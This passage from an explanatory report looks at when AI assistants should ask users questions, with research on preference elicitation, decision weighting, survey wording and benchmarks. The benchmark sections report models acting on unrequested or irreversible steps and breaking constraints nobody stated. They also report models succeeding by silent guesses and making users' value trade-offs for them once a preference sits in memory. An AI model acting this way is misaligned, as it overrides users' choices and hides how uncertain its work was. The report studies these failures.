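Without any answers, each gamble is worth 0.35 on average, so the safe outcome, worth 0.75, is best. One answer can narrow the six possible pairs to two, but the best gamble is then worth only 0.725. Since no single answer changes the decision, a system that looks one step ahead asks nothing and scores 0.75. Two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the score to 0.95. Boutilier subtracted 0.02 for each question, which leaves the user with about 0.90 if the answers are always right.

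Ana's assistant could be in the same position. Asking whether her daughter could stay over during a bad week wouldn't settle where Ana should live. But if her daughter could, the assistant should then ask how Ana would feel about relying on her, and that answer might settle it.

This approach requires a lot of computation. With only four outcomes, the main part of the advance calculation took over three hours on a computer of the time, and the approximations sometimes made the system repeat itself or ask nonsensical questions. Computers are much faster now, but the number of possible conversations still multiplies with every question, and a language model has no fixed list of questions to search. Looking two or three steps ahead is probably the practical compromise. Boutilier also noted that a system could use the same mathematics to maximize profit instead of the user's benefit, which is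 a risk when a shop provides the assistant.

### Guessing from what other people want

An assistant can also ask fewer questions by learning which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this for users with no history. The method, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), covers how people like their answers written, such as with humor, formal definitions or real-world examples.

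CAPE learns from the complete preference profiles of many users. It assumes that a small hidden description of each person, *z*, explains why some preferences occur together. In one version, *z* is one of several types of user. In another, *z* is a set of numbers, and CAPE predicts each preference as a weighted sum of them, plus noise. When a new user answers a question, CAPE updates its probabilities for *z* by Bayes' rule, which changes its predictions for every preference, even those it never asks about. It then picks either the question with the most information gain about *z* or the question about the preference with the most uncertain prediction. The researchers chose between these two rules for each dataset.

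In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks each whether they like a conversational tone. It then asks the user who strongly likes it about humor, and the user who strongly dislikes it about formal definitions.

The data covered medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem. Each problem had 15 preferences CAPE could ask about, and a user typically cared about two to four of them. After five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote a response based on the predicted preferences and judged how well it suited the user. On the scale below, a generic response scores 0 and a response written with the user's full profile scores 100.

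| Method | Medical | Math | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter model, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE has only about 12,000 parameters, yet it beat the reinforcement-learning model by 12 points on average. That model asked nearly fixed sequences of questions, and on the math problems its next question never depended on the last answer. A fourth baseline, a model trained for general conversation, scored 20 to 26.

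Asking nothing and assuming the average user's preferences beat the reinforcement-learning model in three of four areas. CAPE's five questions added only 4 to 6 points to this baseline, so most of CAPE's score came from knowing what people usually want. Choosing the questions adaptively mattered even less, since five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones.

The average preference is a good guide to how much detail someone wants in an explanation, but it shouldn't be the basis for selling a house. If most people in Ana's position put independence first, the assistant can use that as a reasonable first estimate of her priorities, but it still has to ask her. Bose and colleagues recommend letting users correct inferred preferences, and they acknowledge that CAPE doesn't help people form preferences they haven't yet considered.

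### Taking a profile apart

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a model to ask users about their preferences. They borrowed an idea from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by restoring ones that have had noise added. The researchers removed pieces of a user profile, and the model learned to ask questions that would recover them.

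They started with profiles of people's film tastes, which a language model had written from ratings on MovieLens, a public dataset. Gemini 2.0 sorted each profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each piece. One profile listed genres, subgenres, themes, types of humor, three directors and a limited interest in animated musicals. The procedure removed the most specific piece first, in this case the animated musicals, then the directors, and so on until nothing was left. At each stage it recorded the partial profile and the question that would recover the piece just removed. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, then trained on these pairs and learned to start with an empty profile and fill it in by asking questions.

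In the test, the trained model asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it built with the user's real one. Training raised the scores on two measures of word overlap, which both run from 0 to 1: ROUGE rose from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The model also learned to ask in a "funnel" order. It tended to ask about genre and period first, then directors and visual style, and finally details such as special effects.

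The scores depended partly on the simulated user. When the researchers replaced it with a Gemini model that they hadn't trained for the role, it left more questions unanswered and the scores fell. The main comparison was only between the questioner before and after training, so prompting a larger model or using a method like CAPE might have worked just as well.

The more basic problem for planning is that the model was trained to recover the profile. Word overlap rewards every recovered detail, whether or not it would change which film to recommend. A questioner trained this way on Ana's profile would be rewarded for finding out that she can't stand lilies, even if that didn't affect the choice of plan. Starting with general topics is a sensible way to hold a conversation, but the question that decides between Plan A and Plan B could be general or specific.

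### Asking how much a goal matters

If the assistant should ask about Ana's priorities, it also has to choose a form for the question. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that serve several goals, use four common forms. The fall risks in the examples are made up.

| Form | What the assistant might ask Ana | What her answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "From 0 to 100, how important is your independence? And your safety?" | A score for each goal |
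| Ranking | "Which matters more to you?" | An order, but not the size of the gap |
| Trade-off | "Would you stay at home if your yearly chance of a serious fall were 20% there and 8% in assisted living?" | A choice between stated amounts |
| Swing weighting | "Imagine you can't go out alone and have a 20% yearly chance of a serious fall. Which would you improve first: being able to go out alone, or cutting the risk to 8%? If that is worth 100 points, what is the other worth?" | A weight for each stated improvement |

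Ratings are quick, but people tend to rate everything highly. Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues (2024), in *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions*, surveyed 2,454 people in England aged 45 or over. Respondents scored four health goals from 0 to 100. The median scores were 98 for keeping alive, 97 for maintaining independence, 92 for reducing pain and 87 for reducing other symptoms. The researchers asked them to put the goals in order, but 64% gave two goals the same score or left one blank. Most respondents still found the tool easy to use. Ana could honestly give 98 to independence and 97 to safety, and the assistant would learn almost nothing about her priorities.

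Forcing her to rank the two would break the tie, but a question about importance alone would still leave out how far the options differ on each goal, and how much a goal should count depends on that difference. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, illustrates this with a buyer choosing between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each.

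A common procedure gives the best car on each attribute 10 points and the worst 0. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, gets 10 points for price and wins with a weighted total of 7.0, although it is last or joint last on everything else. The most expensive, an Accord, is best on everything else but finishes last. This happens because the procedure spreads a $200 price difference over the full 10 points. The buyer may have been right that price mattered most, but these cars hardly differ in price.

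In principle, the buyer should lower a goal's weight when the options barely differ on it. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested whether people do. Monat reports Fischer's results on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment): 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Questions that state the amounts therefore bring people much closer to full adjustment, but at 0.62 the car buyer would still choose the wrong car, because the Cavalier beats the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94. With full adjustment, the Accord wins easily.

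One explanation, which Monat quotes from earlier researchers, is that people asked about importance describe their general values. If so, Ana's rating of safety would reflect a lasting value, not her priority in this decision. The rating would stay the same even if the assisted-living home offered her a private flat with its own front door, so she would give up far less independence by moving.

Monat draws a different conclusion from the same evidence. Since people won't adjust their weights, Monat argues that analysts should let them rate importance naturally and instead change the scale to run from the worst level a person can imagine to the best. A $200 difference would then count for only a few points. This is reasonable for prices, which already have a scale. For independence, the assistant would have to ask Ana what she pictures at each end, which already means asking about amounts.

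Swing and trade-off questions also produce somewhat different answers. Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, gave both to 307 people with lung cancer in Italy and Belgium. In the trade-off questions, each person chose 12 times between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects and how patients received them. In the swing questions, each person ranked improvements, such as raising the chance of surviving five years from 10% to 40%, and then gave each one points.

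Survival came first overall with both methods, but the order of the other attributes differed. The trade-off choices also produced more unequal weights, similar to Fischer's finding that trade-off judgments gave extra weight to the most important attribute. Each patient's two rankings agreed only moderately (0.53 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). More than 65% of patients found each task easy. If one priority clearly matters most, either method will probably identify it. If Ana's goals are nearly balanced, the choice of method could decide the outcome, so the assistant should try both.

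The amounts in the question matter for goals like hers. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, 333 visitors to a Dutch fair for people over 50 chose between treatments for an imagined life-threatening disease. Most put independence ahead of life expectancy, and a longer life affected their choices only when the gain reached two years. Of the English respondents who gave a full ranking, 44% put keeping alive first and 33% put independence first. The groups and the situations differed too much to attribute the difference in answers to the form of the question alone, but a question about "keeping alive" leaves out how much life is at stake, which a question about two more years would specify.

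With two plans and two goals, a swing question is almost the same as telling Ana the consequences of each plan and asking her to choose. That may be the best question available. The points become more useful when she has other goals too, such as living near her children or leaving them some money.

### When the user doesn't know

Even a well-designed trade-off question depends on Ana being able to imagine both options, and she may never have had a carer in the house or been inside an assisted-living home. Psychologists use the term *constructed preference* for a preference that someone forms while answering or choosing, rather than beforehand.

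Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that assistants mostly treat users as experts who know what they want and only need prompting. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on, so asking how deep they want the tread won't help. The paper's model of such users, COPREF (short for co-constructed preferences), takes three categories from economics and matches each to something an assistant can do.

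- *Search features* need only a question. Most people can say what size they wear.
- *Experience features* need examples. A shopper may not be able to describe a neckline but recognizes a good one on sight.
- *Credence features* need an explanation. Few people have a view on viscose against lyocell until someone tells them the difference.

A simulated COPREF user starts with opinions on a few features and gains an opinion on another whenever the assistant raises it in a suitable way. A bare question works only for search features, and examples and explanations work for those too.

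To check the model against real people, the researchers asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

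This study was small, and its participants were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth. It counted any written answer as a preference formed. No group simply heard the same question twice, so some participants may have answered only because someone had taken the trouble to explain. The results show that people ask for different kinds of help and usually answer after getting it, but not how firmly anyone held the new preference a week later.

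Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a test in which assistants recommend clothes, films or books to simulated COPREF users. Each kind of product had 100 users, each based on a real person's history, and the target was an item that person had bought or rated highly. The assistant talked with the user for up to five turns, searched the catalog and recommended five items. It succeeded only if the user then picked the target, so it had to find the right item and make sure the user knew enough to recognize it.

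Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all of a user's preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with COPREF users. None of the five models exceeded 56% on any kind of product, and none brought out more than 54% of users' preferences on average. Developers have since released stronger models, so these percentages are dated.

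The transcripts suggest where the conversations went wrong. The models typically asked 6 to 10 questions per conversation. GPT-5.2 asked about nine, often in only two or three turns, and a fifth of its questions only asked users to confirm what they had already made clear. For example, when one user asked for a film with a strong adult female lead, the model asked how strict that requirement was. None of the models explained technical features without being asked. They showed examples, but often described them only in terms the user had already mentioned, so the user learned nothing new.

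Asking many questions at the start works well if users can answer them all, and it scored well in earlier tests with all-knowing simulated users. Better examples helped COPREF users more. When the researchers replaced the items' descriptions with complete ones during the conversation, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving it the users' histories brought no such improvement, which is mild evidence against relying on memory to replace conversation.

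COPREF assumes that one suitable example or explanation is always enough for a user to form a preference, and that the user never forgets or revises it. The researchers acknowledge these simplifications, which should make the simulated users easier to help than real ones. Other choices may have made the test harder. For example, the researchers sorted features by comparing each person's purchases with the whole catalog, which made price an experience feature for 60% of the clothes shoppers. In COSHOP, these shoppers couldn't name a budget until they had seen some examples, whereas real shoppers usually can.

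The simulated users also start with a target that determines every preference they will form. An assistant can fail to bring out a preference but can't change the preference itself, so a slanted explanation of viscose would work as well as a fair one. COSHOP can therefore show whether an assistant helps people form preferences, but not whether it steers them.

For Ana, the three categories suggest different kinds of help. She can probably say how much she can spend. Somebody may have to explain how her condition is likely to progress and what a care contract covers. She may have to spend a few days in a care home to know how she would feel about living in one. A week with carers at her own house would be just as useful.

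The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much effort this deserves. If a trial stay made Ana's answer about her priorities right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the answer's value would rise from 7.6 points to 16.9, so the stay would be worthwhile if its drawbacks came to less than 9.3 points. Asking the same question more carefully would have to improve her answer just as much to be equally valuable. The calculation assumes that Ana already has a priority to discover. If she instead forms it during the stay, that week's weather and the neighbor at dinner may influence it.

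## How well current models judge when to ask

Most assistants don't calculate whether a question is worth asking. The language model decides whether to ask as it writes its reply, based on habits from its training. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that letting the model reason for longer doesn't make it ask more. Researchers have measured these habits mostly by giving models tasks that lack important information.

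### Judging an action and carrying it out

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario has an instruction, some background and one action the assistant could take. The model chooses one of four responses:

- *Act* now.
- *Ask for permission*, if the action is clear but the user should approve it.
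- *Request a missing fact*, such as which of two final reports the user means.
- *Refuse*, for example because the action is harmful.

This separates permissions from facts but leaves out priorities. If the proposed action were putting Ana's house on the market, the model could ask for permission, but none of the four responses would let it ask whether safety matters more to her than independence.

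Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleared out of a Downloads folder. The proposed action in one scenario moves a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, and in the other it deletes the image permanently.

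Three computer-science students labeled every scenario, and the simplest way to score a model is to measure how often it agrees with the majority of them. Pochampally describes three gaps that make such a score misleading.

The *responsiveness gap* is the difference between agreeing with people and reacting to what matters. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that requests a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, asks permission if a risky word appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models reacted in the expected direction in 46 to 71% of pairs. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Pochampally had seen the scenarios before writing the rule. But it shows that a rule can score high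 without any grasp of the situation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of any model, 73.4%, but raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

The *elicitation gap* comes from how the researcher asks the question. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, including a reordered menu and an open-ended version with no menu. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting shifted by up to 52.5 percentage points between formats, and Claude Opus 4.8's by only 4.2.

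Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks in which a model could use a simulated tool or send the user a question. All ten models asked less often in these tasks than they had when judging a proposed action, a difference called the *judgment-to-action gap*. The following five models show the range.

| Model | Asked when judging an action | Asked when doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
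| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because several things changed at once. In the tool version, the models had to work out the action for themselves, and the instructions didn't mention permission. A menu that lists "ask for permission" is a strong hint that asking might be right, and Ana's request contains no such hint. So if a model says in a test that it would check before selling someone's house, that is only weak evidence that it would do so.

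Some of the questions were also hard to answer with a yes. When a model stopped to ask during a task, Pochampally's system always replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." This settled nearly all the simple permission questions. When the model had offered a choice, the model still went ahead 65% of the time. Suppose Ana's assistant asks whether she would prefer carers or a visit to the assisted-living home, and she replies with a distracted "yes, go ahead". The assistant should ask again, because it still doesn't know which she wants.

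### Do models react to stakes and reversibility?

The value-of-information calculation implies that an assistant should ask more when a mistake would be serious or permanent. The models did this, but unevenly. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate of acting by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made little difference. The rate fell most, by 78 to 100 points, when the user had not requested the action.

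Given that last result, Ana is somewhat protected because she asked for a plan, not a sale. She would be less protected if she told the assistant to carry out whatever it thought best.

The figures for stakes and reversibility are unreliable. Pochampally found on review that 13 of the 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. With the flawed pairs removed, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 42 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 65 to 100. The two features together have only 11 sound pairs left, which is too few to rank the models.

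The labels are also weak. They come from three students with a background in AI, who may not be typical of the people whose files and calendars are at risk. The students were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and reached no majority on 7. They also tolerated unrequested actions much more than the models did, and a majority would have gone ahead in 8 of the 12 cases. Judged by the students' labels, nine of the ten models were more prone to act when they should have stopped than to stop when they should have acted. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where the students wanted it to stop, and stopped in 19% of those where they wanted it to act.

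The models did much better when they had a clear rule. Pochampally gave three of them written policies on when to ask, and they followed the policies in 97 to 100% of cases. This supports the compromise of requiring a question before every irreversible step, because a developer can write that rule down and expect models to follow it. Conflicts between priorities are harder to capture in a rule.

### Finding the facts that change a plan

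*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models ask about the right things. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses to shifts. The assistant receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts and answers questions about them.

Each task is a mathematical optimization problem, so a solver can find the best plan with and without any given fact. Comparing the two plans shows how much the fact matters, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it can't be carried out. Otherwise, the loss is the difference between the plan's value and the best plan's value, as a fraction of the best plan's value.

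Regret of not knowing a fact = the minimum over plans of [the larger of the plan's loss if the fact holds and its loss if it doesn't]

This is the minimax-regret rule that chose Plan A for Ana, applied to one missing fact at a time. If the regret is zero, the same plan is best whatever the missing fact turns out to be. The researchers also added "twins", facts that sound as important as the ones that matter but have zero regret. In one example, the best route changes if the first van must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, but stays the same if the second van must be back by 10:40.

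| Model | Questions per task | Uncovered facts that mattered | Uncovered twins | First plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better than an assistant that couldn't tell the two apart. Even this advantage disappeared on 17 of the largest tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on those and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

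The models could mostly do the planning when they had every fact from the start. Their first plans were then unworkable on only 5 to 28% of tasks. *HiL Bench* reports a similar drop on other tasks. Given three attempts, models succeeded on 75 to 89% of those tasks with complete information, but on only 4 to 24% when they had to judge when to ask a person.

One rule makes Ask2Decide harder than real life. The operator answers only questions about a specific thing, not open ones like "Are there any other constraints?" The researchers needed this rule to stop models from collecting every fact at once. But a model that starts with open questions might do better with Ana than it does on Ask2Decide.

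### When the user only says that a plan is wrong

If an assistant doesn't ask, the user may still correct its draft. To see how people do this, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the assistant proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. When a language model with no special calibration played the operator, it left that fact out only 7% of the time. A developer who tests with such a simulated user will therefore expect more helpful corrections than people usually give.

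In the version of Ana's calculation where she can change plans later, acting first was worth 82 points because she always corrected a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that when safety comes first she fails to correct the mistake 43% of the time and stays in Plan A. Her average score in that case is 0.57 × 70 + 0.43 × 30 = 52.8, and acting first is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 52.8, or about 75 points.

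Asking a question she is certain to answer correctly is still worth 86 points, so the value of her answer rises from 4 points to about 11. That is more than the 5 points lost by asking, so the assistant should now ask instead of acting first. If her answer is right only 80% of the time, it is worth 4.4 points, which is slightly too little to justify asking.

The 43% was measured for facts, not priorities. It could be too high for Ana because the participants had the facts written in front of them and could see a check of whether each plan worked, and Ana has no such check. But it could be too low because it is a share of replies, not of whole conversations. The assistant could revise its plan twice, and more than 90% of the sessions ended with a workable one. If Ana had two equally good chances to object, her answer would be worth about 7 points instead of 11. She also has only two plans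 to choose from, so a plain "no" might be all the correction the assistant needs.

### Finding unstated preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests preferences instead of facts. In the part closest to planning, a simulated user wants advice on a subject such as restaurants, personal finance or medical care, and has one to three unstated preferences. The assistant can ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. It drafts its advice after each turn and succeeds once a judging model finds that the draft satisfies every preference.

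With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded in about 90% of the medical conversations but only 20 to 50% of the shopping ones. The order of the questions mattered. When a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, and learned of the preference from its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B asked about Indian regions, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

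The most common errors came after the models had identified a preference. They ignored or contradicted it later in the conversation, or applied it only partly in the final advice. So Ana might say clearly that independence comes first and still get a plan that mentions independence but arranges everything around safety.

In another task, writing summaries, the researchers let some simulated users comment on a draft instead of only answering questions. Success rates rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. This is good evidence for showing a draft to people who know what they want. These simulated users did, although those of Saracay and colleagues often didn't.

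The four models were small even in 2025, and much better ones have appeared since. But the test can't measure whether even a newer model knows when to ask, because the assistant had to ask a question every turn. The preferences also never conflicted, because an answer had to satisfy all of them to succeed.

### Results from newer models

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that use a web browser on someone's behalf. A language model rewrote 74 tasks in the words of different kinds of people, such as students and retired people, and the rewritten tasks often left out something the original had specified. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%.

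Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to the task's requirements. Some of the repetition was probably reasonable, because when users wanted to review an action before it went through, the models stopped to ask in 78% of runs, mostly for confirmation.

Performance did not improve when the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask the user at least one question before acting. Its average completion score on the rewritten tasks went from 0.434 to 0.421, which is within the margin of error. On the original action tasks, which already included all the necessary information, success fell from 58% to 47% because the simulated user answered with requirements that weren't in the task. A real user might do that less often, or might have good reasons for a new requirement.

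In 60% of the cases where a rewritten request scored lower than the original, the model had tried to do what the user said and got it wrong. Only 17% lost points solely over requirements the user never mentioned, so missing information wasn't the main problem in these tasks. The share of cases with only unmentioned requirements to blame was 23% for the simulated older users and 6% for the experts, so an assistant that rarely asks may serve older people worst.

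*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the goal, the context or the constraints unclear in 48 computer tasks, then ran five models on them in four kinds of *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some models stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points.

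The models noticed when they didn't know what to produce, but mostly carried on when they didn't know what they were forbidden to do. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the models asked would have let them finish much of the unfinished work, but would have prevented few of the violations. The test is harsh because it counts violations of rules that nobody had told the model. Ana could have such rules too, and might not think to say that her children mustn't hear about her diagnosis from a care agency.

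How often a model asked also depended more on the harness than on the model itself. Two products that run the same model could therefore ask Ana questions at quite different rates.

A model can also succeed by guessing, and a user who saw only the results would think it had understood the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks with ambiguous user requests. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 23 of them, but 20 of those successes were guesses, because it picked an item while at least two readings of the request still led to different choices.

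Telling a model to ask helps only if it can think of a good question. In the legal consultations of *LexPilot* (2026), every model had instructions to ask about missing details. In 26% of cases, even the best one, Claude Opus 5, failed to ask a relevant question that the client could answer.

### Which errors are established

The best-established error is that models ask too little. It appears in tests of planning, web browsing and everyday computer tasks, and in models that competing companies released within months of each other. The size of the problem is less certain, because researchers often choose tasks that need a question. Including requests that seldom need one, such as converting a recipe to metric units, would lower the error rate.

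There is also good evidence that models ask about the wrong things. The strongest comes from Tang and colleagues, because they used a solver to determine which facts mattered. Their finding fits the results from PersonaCUABench, where a large share of questions were about things the user had already said, though a language model classified the questions in that case.

The evidence that models ask too much is weaker. In Pochampally's benchmark, models stopped in 19 to 29% of the scenarios where the students who labeled them thought the model should act, but other people might have wanted it to stop. A model can also ask too rarely and waste the few questions it does ask, and making it ask more often wouldn't make its questions better.

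Hardly any of these results concern priorities. In Ask2Decide, 9% of the hidden facts change what the plan should aim for, but these are facts such as a new price or a revised arrival time. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) comes closer because it includes 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. A good answer explains the trade-off and leaves the decision to the user. When the assistant's memory held nothing relevant, the models made the choice themselves in at most 3% of answers.

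That reassuring result did not hold once the memory contained a preference. When the memory included a note that the user liked short answers, Gemini named an option without giving the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%. Other models did so less often, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 3%. After the researchers planted a preference in the memory, the rates rose to 80% for Gemini and 95% for DeepSeek. If Ana once told her assistant to keep its answers brief, perhaps when she wanted a soup recipe, that could be why it recommends Plan A two years later without mentioning what she would give up.

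## How wording, order and answer options change what people say

A user's answer to a question about priorities depends partly on how the assistant asks it. Survey researchers have studied this effect since at least 1941, usually by giving two random halves of a sample different versions of the same question. If the halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the question.

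In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski describe four steps in answering a question: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and choosing a response. If Ana's assistant asks, "How important is safety to you, from 0 to 10?", it could influence her answer at any of these steps, even by accident.

| Step | What Ana has to do | What could change her answer |
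|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Decide what "safety" covers | Saying "being looked after" instead of "safety" |
| Recall | Think of relevant events | Asking first about her fall last winter |
| Judgment | Weigh what she remembers | Comparing her with a neighbor who broke a hip |
| Response | Turn the result into a number | Running the scale from −5 to +5 instead |

Influencing any of the first three steps may change what Ana thinks she wants, while influencing the last may change only the number she gives. The assistant will plan around that number in both cases.

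### Forbidding and not allowing

The best-known wording experiment dates from 1941. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes how Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first half, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them.

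Later researchers often found similar gaps. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% of people agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. But a US survey that year asked about a speech by an "admitted communist" and found almost no difference, with 35% against allowing it and 34% for forbidding it. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) summarizes a meta-analysis of such experiments. The effect is large on average, but it varies so much between studies that some find the opposite.

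One explanation is that people with no strong view say "no" to both questions because they want neither to ban the speeches nor to endorse them. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* supports this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports experiments in which the verb changed how people with similar attitudes expressed those attitudes as "yes" or "no". Under both explanations, the wording changes the answer but not the opinion behind it.

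An assistant can misread a user by treating "no" to one question as "yes" to the opposite question. Ana might say "no" when the assistant asks whether to rule out selling the house, and also "no" when it asks whether to go ahead with a sale. Together, the two answers show that she is undecided. An assistant that asked only one of the questions would record a priority she doesn't have.

Wording can also affect how people treat the information that follows. In the three experiments in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 people read arguments for and against something, such as barbecues in public parks. Those considering whether to forbid it moved further from their original view than those considering whether to allow it, and judged the arguments on the two sides more evenly. So asking Ana "Should we rule out Plan B?" might make her more open to changing her mind than asking "Should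 we consider Plan B?", whichever plan she preferred at first.

Not every pair of opposites behaves this way. Kamoen and colleagues ran 12 experiments in which people read a text and rated it using 13 pairs of opposite words. Five pairs showed a general wording effect. For example, people rated a text as about 0.6 points more personal, on a roughly seven-point scale, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The other eight pairs showed no general difference. Asking Ana how unsafe her house feels could therefore produce a slightly more positive answer than asking how safe it feels, or the same answer.

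### Lists and scales

People infer from a list of possible answers what kind of answer the questioner expects. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser report asking Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When the question came with a list, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves", but only 4.6% of those who answered in their own words said anything similar.

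The list may have reminded people of something they valued but wouldn't have thought of. It may also have shown them that such a general answer was acceptable. In either case, we can learn little from the listed version about what people would have raised themselves, or from the open version about how they would rank things they forgot to mention.

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) reviews evidence that people tend to choose from the listed options even when the best answer is missing and they are free to add it. This is a problem for menus like the ones Claude writes for developers' programs. Adding an "Other" box is sensible, but many users will probably ignore it. If Ana's main concern is living near her sister, and the menu offers independence, safety, cost and comfort, she may pick one of those four.

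Open questions work better than many researchers once assumed. Krosnick found that less articulate people could answer them, and that in several studies the answers were more reliable and valid than answers to closed questions. An assistant could ask Ana an open question first, then use a list to check for anything she had forgotten. If the list came first, it would shape her answer to the open question.

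People also take information from the answer scale. Schwarz, in *Measurement*, reports an experiment in which Germans said how much television they watched each day. When the scale ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4 hours", 37.5% reported more than 2½ hours. When it ran from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", only 16.2% did. People assumed that the middle of the scale represented a typical viewer and placed themselves in relation to it.

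The numbers next to the answer options can change which answer people choose. In an experiment in *Rating scales numeric values may change the meaning of scale labels*, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone answered on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale was numbered from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the six lowest points, but when it was numbered from −5 to +5, only 13% did. People seem to have read 0 at the bottom of the scale as a lack of success and −5 as failure.

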